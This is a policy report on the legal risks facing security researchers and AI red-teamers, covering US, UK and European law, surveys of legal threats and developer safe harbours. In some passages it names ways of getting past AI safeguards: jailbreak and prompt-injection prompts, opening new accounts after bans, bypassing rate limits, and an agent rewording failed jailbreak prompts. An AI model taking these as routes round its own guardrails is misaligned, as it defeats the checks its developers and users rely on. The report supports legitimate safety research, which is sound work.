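*Above the Parapets* describes stockpiling as happening "at scale", which 36 interviews cannot establish. However, keeping a flaw secret has become more dangerous now that AI models can find flaws quickly. The same summary notes that Anthropic had reported finding 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and that only 97 of the vulnerabilities had patches at the time. An attacker with a similar model might well find the flaw a researcher is hiding.

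A few participants suffered much worse than a lost project. One spent many months in prison, and more than one had a conviction that a court later overturned. Armed police confronted a participant who had emailed people to warn them of a security incident. Another was threatened over work done in graduate school and lost weight from being too frightened to eat.

Researchers who study social media and other online communities reported a growing number of politically motivated threats. One described a university that had shut down entire research programmes and laid off researchers under political pressure. Better computer-misuse laws would do little to prevent such threats and pressure.

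The study's title comes from a participant's remark that researchers expose themselves to liability by publishing their results, whereas bad actors do not publish theirs. This is a strong argument against broad laws, which are likely to deter researchers who publish under their own names more than bad actors who stay hidden. But an abandoned project is not always a loss. If a legal warning had stopped the Zurich team before it posted on Reddit, the forum's members would have been better off and science would have lost little.

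### How often threats become lawsuits

Two surveys give a rough idea of how often researchers face legal action. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, invited 1,369 people from mailing lists about security flaws, and 110 vulnerability researchers completed the survey. *Under Pressure* (2026), by the journalists Doe (a pseudonym) and Whittaker, surveyed 112 people reached through the journalists' own websites and social media.

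| | Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | Doe and Whittaker |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 110 vulnerability researchers | 90 security researchers and 22 journalists |
| Received a legal threat | 22% | 52% of the researchers |
| Lawsuits | 2 people had been defendants | 8% of those who reported a legal threat to themselves or their employer |
| Effect on work | Over 38% had avoided a target because of legal concerns | 44% said fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected their work |

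The two surveys do not show that threats have become more common. People who had received threats had more reason to answer an advertisement for a survey about threats, as Doe and Whittaker acknowledged.

In the 2017 survey, about half the respondents had feared legal action, but only two had ever been defendants in court. This does not necessarily mean the fear is exaggerated, because an effective deterrent would also produce few lawsuits by leading researchers to avoid hostile companies. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target, so the answers were not entirely consistent.

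Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tried to avoid leading respondents by asking about legal concerns alongside four other possible reasons for rejecting a target, such as a lack of computing infrastructure. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly that legal concerns had put them off as to agree strongly with the other reasons. Legal risk was a serious obstacle for a sizeable minority, though it did not determine what most respondents studied.

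In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 63% of those who had received a legal threat did not retract or change their work. Some of the others retracted because their employer did not want to risk a lawsuit, or because they had no lawyer. A legally weak threat can therefore succeed against a researcher who cannot afford legal advice or a court case.

disclose.io keeps a worldwide archive called *Research Threats*, which listed 75 confirmed incidents in July 2026. The number is small, but many threats never become public. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that they could not say how many times a company had threatened a client of theirs. The archive is probably better at recording prosecutions and lawsuits, which are harder to keep quiet.

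The legal consequences have sometimes been severe. A German court fined a programmer €3,000 for unauthorised access after he found a database password in a company's software and reported the problem. Police had seized all his work equipment, and he waited nearly a year and a half to get his computer and hard drives back. In 2024 the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued Connor Goodwolf and obtained a restraining order against him after he told a local television station what a ransomware gang had stolen from the city.

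Other cases led to no legal action. In May 2026 someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched flaws in Windows, with code to exploit them. Microsoft responded with a statement mentioning its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with the police. After security researchers read this as a threat, the company said it did not intend to take legal action solely over legitimate research. A researcher deciding whether to publish would have had to take the first statement seriously, because she could not have known that the second would follow.

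There is also some evidence that the law has become less dangerous for researchers. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, concluded that the risks under the CFAA, the DMCA and terms of service are now better understood and "in some respects considerably improved". Many of Park and Thomas's participants doubted that such improvements would last, because these often depend on informal decisions and non-binding guidance. Researchers probably overestimate their chance of being taken to court, but their fear of being threatened with legal action seems well founded.

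### Evidence from AI evaluators

No comparable survey of people who test AI models appears to exist. The closest substitute is a set of observations that Longpre and colleagues drew from informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues. They reported that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try a method, then copy whatever seems safe. This can delay important safety research or narrow its scope.

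Fear also affected what researchers chose to study. Some had an incentive to test milder attacks rather than dangerous ones, or text rather than images that might offend more. Others shared their findings only with a few close contacts, so fewer people could check the results or act on them. These accounts closely resemble what the security researchers described. But Longpre and colleagues were campaigning for a safe harbour and did not count how many people changed their plans, so their observations are weaker evidence than either survey.

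AI evaluators were worried mainly about losing their accounts. This is a more likely penalty than a lawsuit and can end a project just as effectively. Security researchers can usually keep examining a device they have bought, even after the manufacturer objects. Interviews with security researchers may therefore understate how much power a developer has over AI evaluators, even if those interviews overstate the danger of prosecution.

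The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) and the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, wrote that resources and support for independent researchers were "almost non-existent". Both represent or employ such researchers, so they are not neutral, but they know the field well.

### Precautions

Many of Park and Thomas's participants recommended thinking about legal risk early and taking legal advice before starting a risky project. A lawyer can still suggest a safer method then. After a researcher has been threatened, a lawyer can only help with the response, though some companies backed down as soon as a lawyer appeared on the researcher's behalf.

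Researchers who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly positive about it. Their experiences with their institutions' lawyers varied widely and were negative on balance. Some universities protected their staff against legal letters and lawsuits, but one participant said that institutional lawyers "are not there to protect the researcher". Those who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Nobody has tested whether hiring a lawyer improves the outcome, and researchers who can afford one may differ in other ways from those who cannot.

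A university affiliation can help researchers get permission for testing, even if the university's lawyers are no help. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had two academics and two independent researchers ask 75 companies for permission to test their products. Only a minority agreed, but the academics were about six times as likely as the independent researchers to get permission. Both academics were well known, so a doctoral student should expect a smaller advantage. Two people who had agreed to help with the experiment withdrew because they feared retaliation from companies, which shows that researchers can be wary of even asking.

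Participants also advised telling the institution about a project early, so that a company's complaint does not surprise it. But outsiders can sometimes use open-records requests to obtain emails from public universities, which is why Park and Albert include these requests in their guide to legal risks. A researcher should therefore be careful about what she puts in writing, especially to people who are not her lawyer.

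Collecting less data reduces both the harm a study can do and the legal risk. Participants suggested using public data where possible and collecting as little other data as they could. An earlier interview study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, led to similar advice. Gizmodo reported that the centre rated logging in with found credentials as high-risk, but automated network scanning as low-risk if it collected minimal data and let administrators opt out. An AI evaluator can apply the same principle by testing for data leaks with invented records in her own accounts.

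Some precautions work less well for AI testing. Participants mentioned avoiding contracts altogether, which is rarely possible with a hosted model. Others published anonymously, but a developer may be able to match published prompts to the account that sent them. Anonymity also deprives academics of credit. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 74% of the researchers put their names on their reports.

An intermediary can report a flaw without revealing who found it, but researchers who contact the company themselves need to word the report carefully. In 2022 four students in Malta emailed the makers of FreeHour, a timetabling app, about flaws they had found. They gave the company 90 days to fix them and asked whether they might be eligible for a reward. FreeHour later said that its lawyers had advised it to tell the police, partly because of the deadline and the mention of payment. The police arrested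 three of the students and searched their homes. Security researchers commonly set a 90-day deadline, but a company that has never received such a report may mistake it for blackmail, particularly if the same email mentions money.

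## Legal and voluntary protection for good-faith research in the United States

Congress has never written a defence for security researchers into the CFAA. Researchers in the United States rely on a Justice Department policy about whom to charge, a temporary exemption from one part of copyright law, and voluntary promises by companies. All three were originally meant for research on security flaws, and they fit research on biased or harmful AI output less well.

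### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice instructed federal prosecutors that they "should decline prosecution" under the CFAA if the conduct was good-faith security research. Under the department's definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, the researcher must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety.

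These conditions exclude many people who might call themselves researchers. Auernheimer and Spitler collected 114,000 email addresses when a handful would have proved the flaw, so they would have struggled to show that they had tried to avoid harm. Someone who demands money to keep quiet about a flaw is not acting in good faith either, and the department gave extortion as an example when it announced the policy.

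Under the policy, prosecutors also should not bring a federal charge solely because someone broke an access restriction in a website's terms of service. The department listed creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which Wilson and Mislove had sued for the freedom to do, among its examples of conduct that did not warrant a charge. But the department treats access as unauthorised once the owner has expressly revoked permission, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the person received and understood. This is close to the rule in *Power Ventures*, so the policy gives little reassurance to a researcher who continues after such a letter.

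It is less clear how the policy applies to AI. A researcher can fairly call it a security flaw if a jailbreak makes a chatbot write malware, but few people would use that term if the chatbot gave women worse career advice than men, even though that is also worth fixing. HackerOne, the flaw-reporting platform, asked the department for guidance on AI testing but had not received it by January 2026. That month, its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", as Johnson (2026) reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

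This gap is narrower in practice, because a researcher who tests for bias through her own account mostly risks breaking the terms of service, and the department does not prosecute for that alone. She would need the good-faith clause only if she went further, for example by getting past an access control. A security researcher could then ask the prosecutor to drop the case under the policy, but a bias researcher might not be able to.

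The policy's main weakness is that nobody can enforce it. The department states that the policy creates no right "enforceable at law", so a researcher charged despite it could not ask the judge to dismiss the case on that ground. Private companies can still sue her under the CFAA, and state prosecutors can charge her under state laws such as the New Jersey statute that featured in Auernheimer's trial. The department can also withdraw the policy without asking Congress. It had not done so by late August 2026, when disclose.io quoted the policy as current in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*.

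A formal policy may also prevent academics from getting a ruling on what the statute means. The *Sandvig* researchers could bring their case only because Judge Bates found the threat of prosecution credible, and academics who sued today would find such a threat harder to prove.

On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted companies conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations. Two officials must approve each operation, and each company must put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the rules. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter, noted that the memorandum does not amend the CFAA or mention good-faith research. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded that it purports to protect companies from federal prosecution but apparently not from civil suits. A company that hits an innocent third party's server in an approved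 operation could therefore face the same kind of lawsuit as a researcher covered by the charging policy.

### Copyright law and the 2024 request on AI

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who breaks the encryption on a program can violate the section even if she owns the device and copies nothing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions for classes of works whose lawful use the section is hindering, or is likely to hinder in the next three years. The Librarian does so on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

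One exemption covers computer programs that people examine for good-faith security research. It became more useful in 2021, when researchers no longer had to show that their work complied with every other law before relying on it (GitHub, *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights*, 2021). They still may not distribute the tools they use to get past a technical lock, which makes their results harder for others to check. The exemption also protects them only from liability under section 1201. The regulation states that it "is not a safe harbor from, or defense to, liability" under other laws, and names the CFAA among them.

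In October 2023 the Copyright Office agreed to consider exempting access to generative AI models for research on bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Starts Rulemaking on New AI, Repair Exemptions* (2023). The request later expanded to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI, which includes problems such as discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic output and synthetic intimate images. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, argued that the many signatories of a letter on the subject showed that the lack of clear protection was likely to deter research. The Department of Justice and members of Congress wrote to the Copyright Office in favour of protecting AI research, as did the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Office must consult. NTIA supported an exemption and, according to Law360's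 *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, wanted it to be similar in style to the one for security research.

The Librarian refused the request in October 2024. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reported that one reason was that supporters had not produced enough evidence that section 1201 deterred people from testing AI models. This is hard to prove, since researchers who quietly drop a project leave few traces. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, had a better reason, as she thought the harms supporters described came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201.

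Perlmutter's point is strong, because an exemption from copyright law would not stop OpenAI from closing researchers' ChatGPT accounts. In her recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she suggested that many of the issues might be for Congress or other agencies to address. Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said that the refusal was not a judgment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

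The refusal therefore came with some good news for researchers. In the account of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which took part in the campaign, the Copyright Office concluded that three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201:

- using prompt injection or jailbreak prompts to get past an AI model's guardrails;
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension;
- bypassing a rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can make in a given time.

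Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, was a little too confident when he told Security Magazine that researchers acting in good faith could now use these techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". The Copyright Office advises on exemptions, but judges decide what section 1201 means, and companies are still trying to extend it. Google sued SerpAPI, which scrapes its search results, under the section. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but left Google free to file it again, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*. Reddit had also brought a section 1201 claim against SerpAPI.

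The clarification concerns only copyright law and has no effect on the CFAA. A researcher who relies on it to open a new account after a ban would be doing one of the riskier things she could do under *Power Ventures*.

Section 1201 probably still forbids some AI research. Suppose a phone app runs a small AI model on the device and protects it with encryption. A researcher may break the encryption to look for security flaws if she meets the exemption's conditions. But testing whether the model understands some accents better than others is probably not security research, in which case the exemption does not apply. Few AI safety researchers work this way at present, because most of the models they care about run on the developer's servers.

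The security research exemption looks likely to be renewed in the next rulemaking. Several people, including the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin, petitioned to renew it in 2026 (*Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*). On 28 October the Register announced that she intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

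Renewal leaves an exemption unchanged, so extending one to research on bias requires a separate petition with new evidence. The Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, but its overview of the proceeding does not mention AI trustworthiness. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Anyone who asks again for an AI exemption will need to answer Perlmutter by identifying research that section 1201 itself prevents. Research on an encrypted model on a phone would be a better example than research halted by a suspended chatbot account.

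### Safe harbours from AI developers

As Perlmutter noted, developers control access, so they could also remove much of the risk themselves. Longpre and colleagues asked them for two commitments. In a *legal* safe harbour, a developer protects good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow its vulnerability disclosure policy, which is its rules for outsiders who report flaws. In a *technical* safe harbour, it protects their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use if they lose access to the model.

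Longpre and colleagues extended the Justice Department's definition of good faith beyond security to cover attempts to elicit any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally disallows. Their definition would protect a researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives discriminatory advice in the same way as one who tests whether it writes malware.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggested two ways to run a technical safe harbour. A developer could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers' accounts to authorise, or it could offer a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts. Under the first, a project can continue without interruption, but an independent researcher has to persuade an institution to vouch for her. The second is open to any researcher, but she may lose weeks of work waiting for an answer.

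A researcher's protection also depends on how the company words its promise. If the company promises only not to sue, a prosecutor can still bring charges. If it states that it authorises the testing, the main element of the CFAA offence, unauthorised access, is missing. Explicit authorisation therefore protects a researcher better than a promise not to sue, but a company cannot give permission on behalf of its customers or of other companies whose systems she reaches.

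*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and another group of researchers, dealt with what happens after somebody finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for reports and rules of engagement for the people who write them. They also called for developers to open disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and include a legal safe harbour, and for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it affects. This infrastructure would be especially useful for jailbreaks, because they often work on several companies' models and a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the others exposed.

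HackerOne turned part of this programme into a text that companies can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It published the text in January 2026, building on an earlier version for ordinary security research. A company that signs up can display a banner on its HackerOne profile. It promises not to take legal action over research that meets the conditions, and to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. The second promise is unusual, and it is valuable because a developer's own promise not to sue does not bind third parties. However, the framework is voluntary, and Johnson named no AI developer that had adopted it at launch. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer his questions.

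### What developers offer instead

The leading developers have preferred to choose their testers. OpenAI's schemes produce useful tests, but the company decides who takes part. It selects the members of its red-teaming network from applicants and decides when to commission them and what they work on. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate programme for work on safety and misuse.

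Longpre and colleagues had criticised such programmes for favouritism. They described a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get in, and said that others might get no reply. They acknowledged that a backlog of applications could explain some of this. Their evidence was informal, but no developer at the time had to give reasons for rejecting an applicant, so those rejected could not tell whether favouritism had played a part.

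Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy is closer to a safe harbour, although it is mainly about security. It describes good-faith research as testing done for the "sole purpose" of finding a flaw to report. Researchers may do only what they reasonably need to prove that the flaw exists, and may not copy or delete data. They must wait for notice from Anthropic before telling anyone else about the flaw. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Johnson's account of the policy does not mention a deadline after which researchers may publish regardless. Such a deadline gives researchers some leverage over a slow company.

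Developers have begun to sell or lend their more capable models to vetted users for cybersecurity work. In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for offensive security work. According to *Policy Pulse*, the model completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model. The rate for customers in the defensive tier, Daybreak Blue, was 2%, so passing that tier's lighter check made almost no difference to such requests. Google restricted its Gemini Cyber model to vetted defenders in September. *Policy Pulse* (2026), which reported this restriction, also said that Anthropic had paused external safety testing, which shows how quickly a company can withdraw access that it gives at its own discretion.

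These schemes mostly help people use AI models to test *other* systems. A verified professional may find it easier to get the model to produce an exploit, but verification does not give her permission to publish a critical study of the model itself. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" still applies to anyone who does not have an exception.

### Whether a safe harbour would shelter malicious users

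Developers have an understandable reason to hesitate before promising not to act against researchers, because a scammer caught jailbreaking a model could claim to be a researcher. The usual reply is that the conditions of a safe harbour exclude scammers, because they do not avoid harm or report what they find.

This reply is convincing for a legal safe harbour, because a company or court applies the conditions afterwards, when there is evidence of what the person did. Glen Mangham's claim to be an ethical hacker failed partly because he had reported nothing to Facebook. A scammer who had sent the model's emails to real victims would have an even weaker claim to good faith. He would also gain little from the promise, since someone prepared to commit fraud is unlikely to worry about being sued for breach of contract.

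The technical safe harbour is harder to defend in this way, because a developer has to decide whether to suspend an account while the requests are still arriving. It does not yet know whether the user will report the result or exploit it, so conditions about motive and later conduct do not help it decide in time. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* quotes draft guidance from January 2025 in which NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledged that security research and misuse may not be easy to tell apart "without additional context".

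Both designs that Longpre and colleagues suggested avoid the problem, though each has drawbacks. If a university vouches for a researcher in advance, the developer knows who she is before she sends anything. The remaining danger is that somebody steals or abuses her account. OpenAI has tried to reduce this risk by requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. If the developer relies on appeals, it can still suspend an account before reviewing the case. A scammer then gains only the chance to lie to a reviewer, which is little help to someone who can already open another account.

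A developer can offer a technical safe harbour without turning off its safeguards, because it can leave a researcher's account open while the model continues to refuse her requests. Developers should worry more about an honest researcher who succeeds. If she gets a model to produce instructions for a dangerous weapon, the text is just as dangerous whatever her intentions, and any method she publishes will work for other people. Under a sensible safe harbour, developers would therefore limit what researchers may keep and publish, as well as considering their motives. Anthropic's rule that researchers do no more than they need to prove a flaw is a reasonable example to follow.

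Developers may underestimate how much vetting disadvantages independent researchers. In Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' experiment, academics got permission to test products far more often than independent researchers did. A safe harbour that depends entirely on institutions would probably repeat that pattern. It would keep out some malicious users, but also people like Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney banned after he exposed its copying. An appeals process for people without an institution would be useful.

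### State bills on frontier AI

States have begun to regulate the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. In August 2026, disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examined ten bills from seven states, including four bills that had become law. They typically require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents. They create no liability for researchers, but they also do not protect good-faith researchers who use a frontier model in their work.

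Several bills list AI-enabled cyberattacks among the risks that developers must plan for. Their definitions differ in whether they would also cover a researcher who uses AI to test a system with its owner's permission.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Cyber risk that developers must address | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668; Illinois HB 3506 | In committee | An attack that a model conducts or assists | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
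| California SB 53; Illinois SB 315; New York's RAISE Act | Law | An attack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Law | As in California, but only if the access was unauthorised | As in California |
| Massachusetts S 3228 | In negotiation between the two chambers | As in California | As in California |
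| New Jersey A 5275 / S 4446 | Not enacted | Does not name cyberattacks | 25 deaths |

Two further New York bills concern outside verification of developers and minimum standards for their safety frameworks.

Read literally, none of these measures affects ordinary security research, because an authorised test of a company's website will not kill 50 people. disclose.io accepts this but argues that a developer that has to address catastrophic cyberattacks will want to stop its model from helping with any attack, not only those that meet the threshold. Since the developer cannot easily tell a tester from an intruder, its model may refuse to help either.

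The argument is plausible, and disclose.io calls its last step an inference. Developers were refusing requests for help with hacking before legislators drafted any of these bills, and they have commercial and ethical reasons to continue. Such refusals do hinder legitimate security work. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in July 2026, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts at analysis, so its staff ran a model with downloadable weights on their own machines. But this does not show whether state law has made developers stricter. Finding out would require comparing how often the same models refused the same authorised work before and after the laws took effect.

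Connecticut has the best definition of a cyberattack. It requires access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so it excludes tests the owner has permitted. disclose.io wants other states to copy this wording. It matters most for AI agents, because an agent may run an authorised test for hours with nobody watching each step, and a definition based only on human oversight could count that test as a cyberattack.

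Even Connecticut's law does not require developers to allow requests from authorised testers. disclose.io proposes adding a sentence to each bill stating that nothing in the bill requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test. The sentence would not change anyone's legal duties, since none of the bills imposes such a requirement now. It might still help, because a company's lawyers could cite it if an auditor asked why the model had answered a request that looked like hacking. It would not help a researcher who wants to test the model itself against the developer's wishes.

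Congress could make the state definitions irrelevant by passing the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. It contains no provision for security research, and as of late August it had no hearing scheduled.

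## Reform of computer-misuse law in the United Kingdom and Europe

Researchers could rely on a statutory defence in court even if the prosecutor disagreed, which they cannot do with the US Justice Department's charging policy. The British government has promised to add such a defence to the Computer Misuse Act (CMA), but according to people briefed on its plans in May 2026, only a few hundred researchers could use it. Belgium and Portugal already protect researchers by law, whatever their nationality or qualifications.

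### From the CyberUp campaign to the King's Speech

Parliament passed the CMA in 1990, when the modern security industry hardly existed. The Act was largely a response to a hack in the mid-1980s. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, recalled in a debate (Hansard, 2024) that hackers and a technology journalist had broken into British Telecom's Prestel system.

The CyberUp Campaign has called for a statutory defence since 2020. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the campaign found that year that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs. A campaign's own survey is weak evidence of the real danger. The Home Office announced in 2021 that it would explore reform. Under CyberUp's proposed defence, courts would consider whether the benefits of an act outweighed the harm, whether it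 was proportionate, what the person intended and whether they were competent to do it. In an earlier submission to Parliament, CyberUp also sought protection from "unjust civil litigation", which a defence to a criminal charge would not provide.

Labour proposed a public interest defence while in opposition, but at first resisted it in government. In January 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, rejected amendments to a data bill, saying criminals could exploit them as a loophole. He had backed a defence when he was the government's chief scientific adviser. That December, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence that would let researchers "spot and share vulnerabilities", according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*.

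Supporters spent early 2026 trying to turn this promise into law. Peers tabled amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have created the defence, then withdrew them. On 24 February, MPs debated two new clauses for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would have required only a government review of the CMA within a year. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) gives the text of both. One defined ethical vulnerability research as access, "whether authorised or otherwise", by someone who intended to find weaknesses and improve security. The researcher would have had to keep the findings secure and share them only with the people responsible for the system, a condition that would have suited a consultant better than an academic who intended to publish.

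The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Home Office was already conducting a review, and that a workable defence would have to apply across the whole economy. He said the question was "not whether we will reform the Computer Misuse Act, but simply how". The MPs withdrew the clauses.

On 4 March, Lord Katz told peers that the government was developing a limited defence to the section 1 offence of unauthorised access, for "trusted" researchers (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The government had briefed more than 100 industry and expert stakeholders, including the owners of systems that researchers might test. Lord Katz said it would legislate when parliamentary time allowed, and Clement-Jones withdrew another amendment.

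In May the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included reform of the CMA in a National Security Bill. The accompanying documents also proposed new search powers and Cyber Crime Risk Orders to control the behaviour of cyber criminals. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that there was no draft legislation and that the documents did not settle whether researchers would get a formal defence.

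The promised National Security Bill is separate from the similarly named National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which lets ministers designate bodies that threaten the United Kingdom on behalf of foreign powers. The Act did not contain the researchers' defence. It received Royal Assent on 8 July, according to the government page *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), and that month CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the National Security Bill as "forthcoming". The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was further along, but the government had introduced it without any reform of the CMA. Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026) reported that a major vote on that bill was due in late November.

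### The reported conditions

The publicly known details of the defence therefore come from a press report, not a bill. A week after the King's Speech, several people briefed on the proposals described them to The Record for its article *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposals, so the conditions may change.

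Under the first condition, the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Scanning means sending automated requests to many machines to see which respond, what software they run and whether it has known weaknesses. Critics objected that commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already do this continuously from outside British jurisdiction. The defence would not cover more intrusive work that is standard in the industry elsewhere, such as entering a criminal group's servers to understand an attack.

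Researchers would also have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without confirming that it was real, judging how serious it was or finding out whether an attacker could exploit it. Security professionals said this would make a report nearly worthless, because owners routinely demand proof before they act. The condition has a sensible aim, which is to stop someone who stumbles on a stranger's records from reading further. But Anthropic's disclosure policy achieves this with less damage to the research, by letting people do what they reasonably need to prove that a flaw exists.

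The third condition would require accredited researchers to carry out tests themselves, not direct others to do so. This would stop them from lending their status to unqualified people, but it would also rule out the way most security companies work, with senior staff supervising juniors and automated tools.

The defence would be open only to British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, the only body that can award chartered status in the profession. Officials reportedly said that about 300 people hold this accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector. Even fewer could use the defence if any of the 300 are not British.

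Critics called the accreditation requirement "pay to play". It would exclude most academics, hobbyists, bug bounty hunters and people at small firms, who find a significant share of reported flaws. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said that such rules "criminalise the individual, not the act", since the same scan could be lawful for an accredited researcher and a crime for an unaccredited colleague. The nationality rule would have the same effect. It may be meant to exclude people working for hostile states, but it would also exclude a French engineer who had spent her career defending British hospitals.

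These conditions are hard to reconcile with what ministers told Parliament. Narayan wanted a defence that worked across the economy, and Katz said industry had asked for one workable for a range of researchers. Some of The Record's sources suspected that the government was mainly concerned with its own legal exposure. They said officials had acknowledged in meetings that the CMA constrained the police and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The agency said its activities comply with the law.

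### Whether a broader defence would shelter criminals

The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give malicious actors legal cover. Lord Fuller raised the same concern in the March debate, warning of a "hacker's charter".

The worry is most reasonable when the police catch an intruder early. Suppose they arrest someone who has broken into a hospital's network but has not yet taken anything. Under a broad defence, he could say that he was about to report the flaw, and prosecutors might have to disprove this, depending on how Parliament worded the clause. Some guilty people would probably escape conviction.

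As with a legal safe harbour, a condition such as prompt reporting would limit this problem. Glen Mangham, the Facebook intruder, would have failed to meet that condition. Accreditation is a cruder way to exclude people like him, and it would also exclude Daniel Cuthbert, the consultant convicted after typing a few characters into a charity website's address line. Even with chartered status, Cuthbert would have struggled to qualify, since testing one website by hand is not obviously scanning. The reported reform would probably not have prevented his conviction, which British security researchers have pointed to for two decades.

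Industry representatives say that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. They have an interest in making this claim, and a country might not notice or publicise the cases it lost. Still, opponents of a broad defence should be able to point to a criminal who escaped prosecution because of one of these laws.

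The alternative is to trust prosecutors. One researcher told The Record about entering a criminal's network during an investigation and later raising the matter with a senior police officer, who said not to worry because the Crown Prosecution Service would consider the public interest. The American charging policy, by contrast, is written down. A company cannot easily get insurance, or send junior staff to do the work, on the basis of a police officer's reassurance.

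### An AI safety researcher under the reported conditions

Suppose a researcher at a London university wants to measure how often a hosted chatbot will write scam emails. Her script sends a thousand jailbreak prompts through her own account, and an AI agent rewords the prompts that fail. Whether this is an offence under section 1 is arguable. If prosecutors thought it was, she would need the defence.

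| Reported condition | Her project | Does she meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning only | Her prompts make the model run and write text | No |
| Stopping when she finds a flaw | She needs repeated trials to measure how often the model complies | No |
| Testing in person | She runs the script, but an agent chooses some of the prompts | Unclear |
| British nationality | Depends on her citizenship | Possibly |
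| Chartered status | She is an academic who studies AI | Almost certainly not |

A researcher who fails one condition would lose the defence, and she fails at least two whatever her nationality or qualifications. The duty to stop is particularly badly suited to AI. A flaw in ordinary software usually appears every time someone tests for it, so a researcher learns little by finding it again. But a chatbot may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. If the researcher stopped at her first success, she could not tell the developer whether she had found a serious weakness or a fluke.

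The proposals also do not address AI agents, according to The Record. A researcher who used an agent would be testing in person if the law treated it as a tool, like a script, but not if the law treated it as somebody working on her behalf. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need to run automated scanning and "agentic red-teaming" at machine speed. Rapid7 would benefit from a broad legal defence, but Malik is right that a rule written for people testing by hand would soon be out of date.

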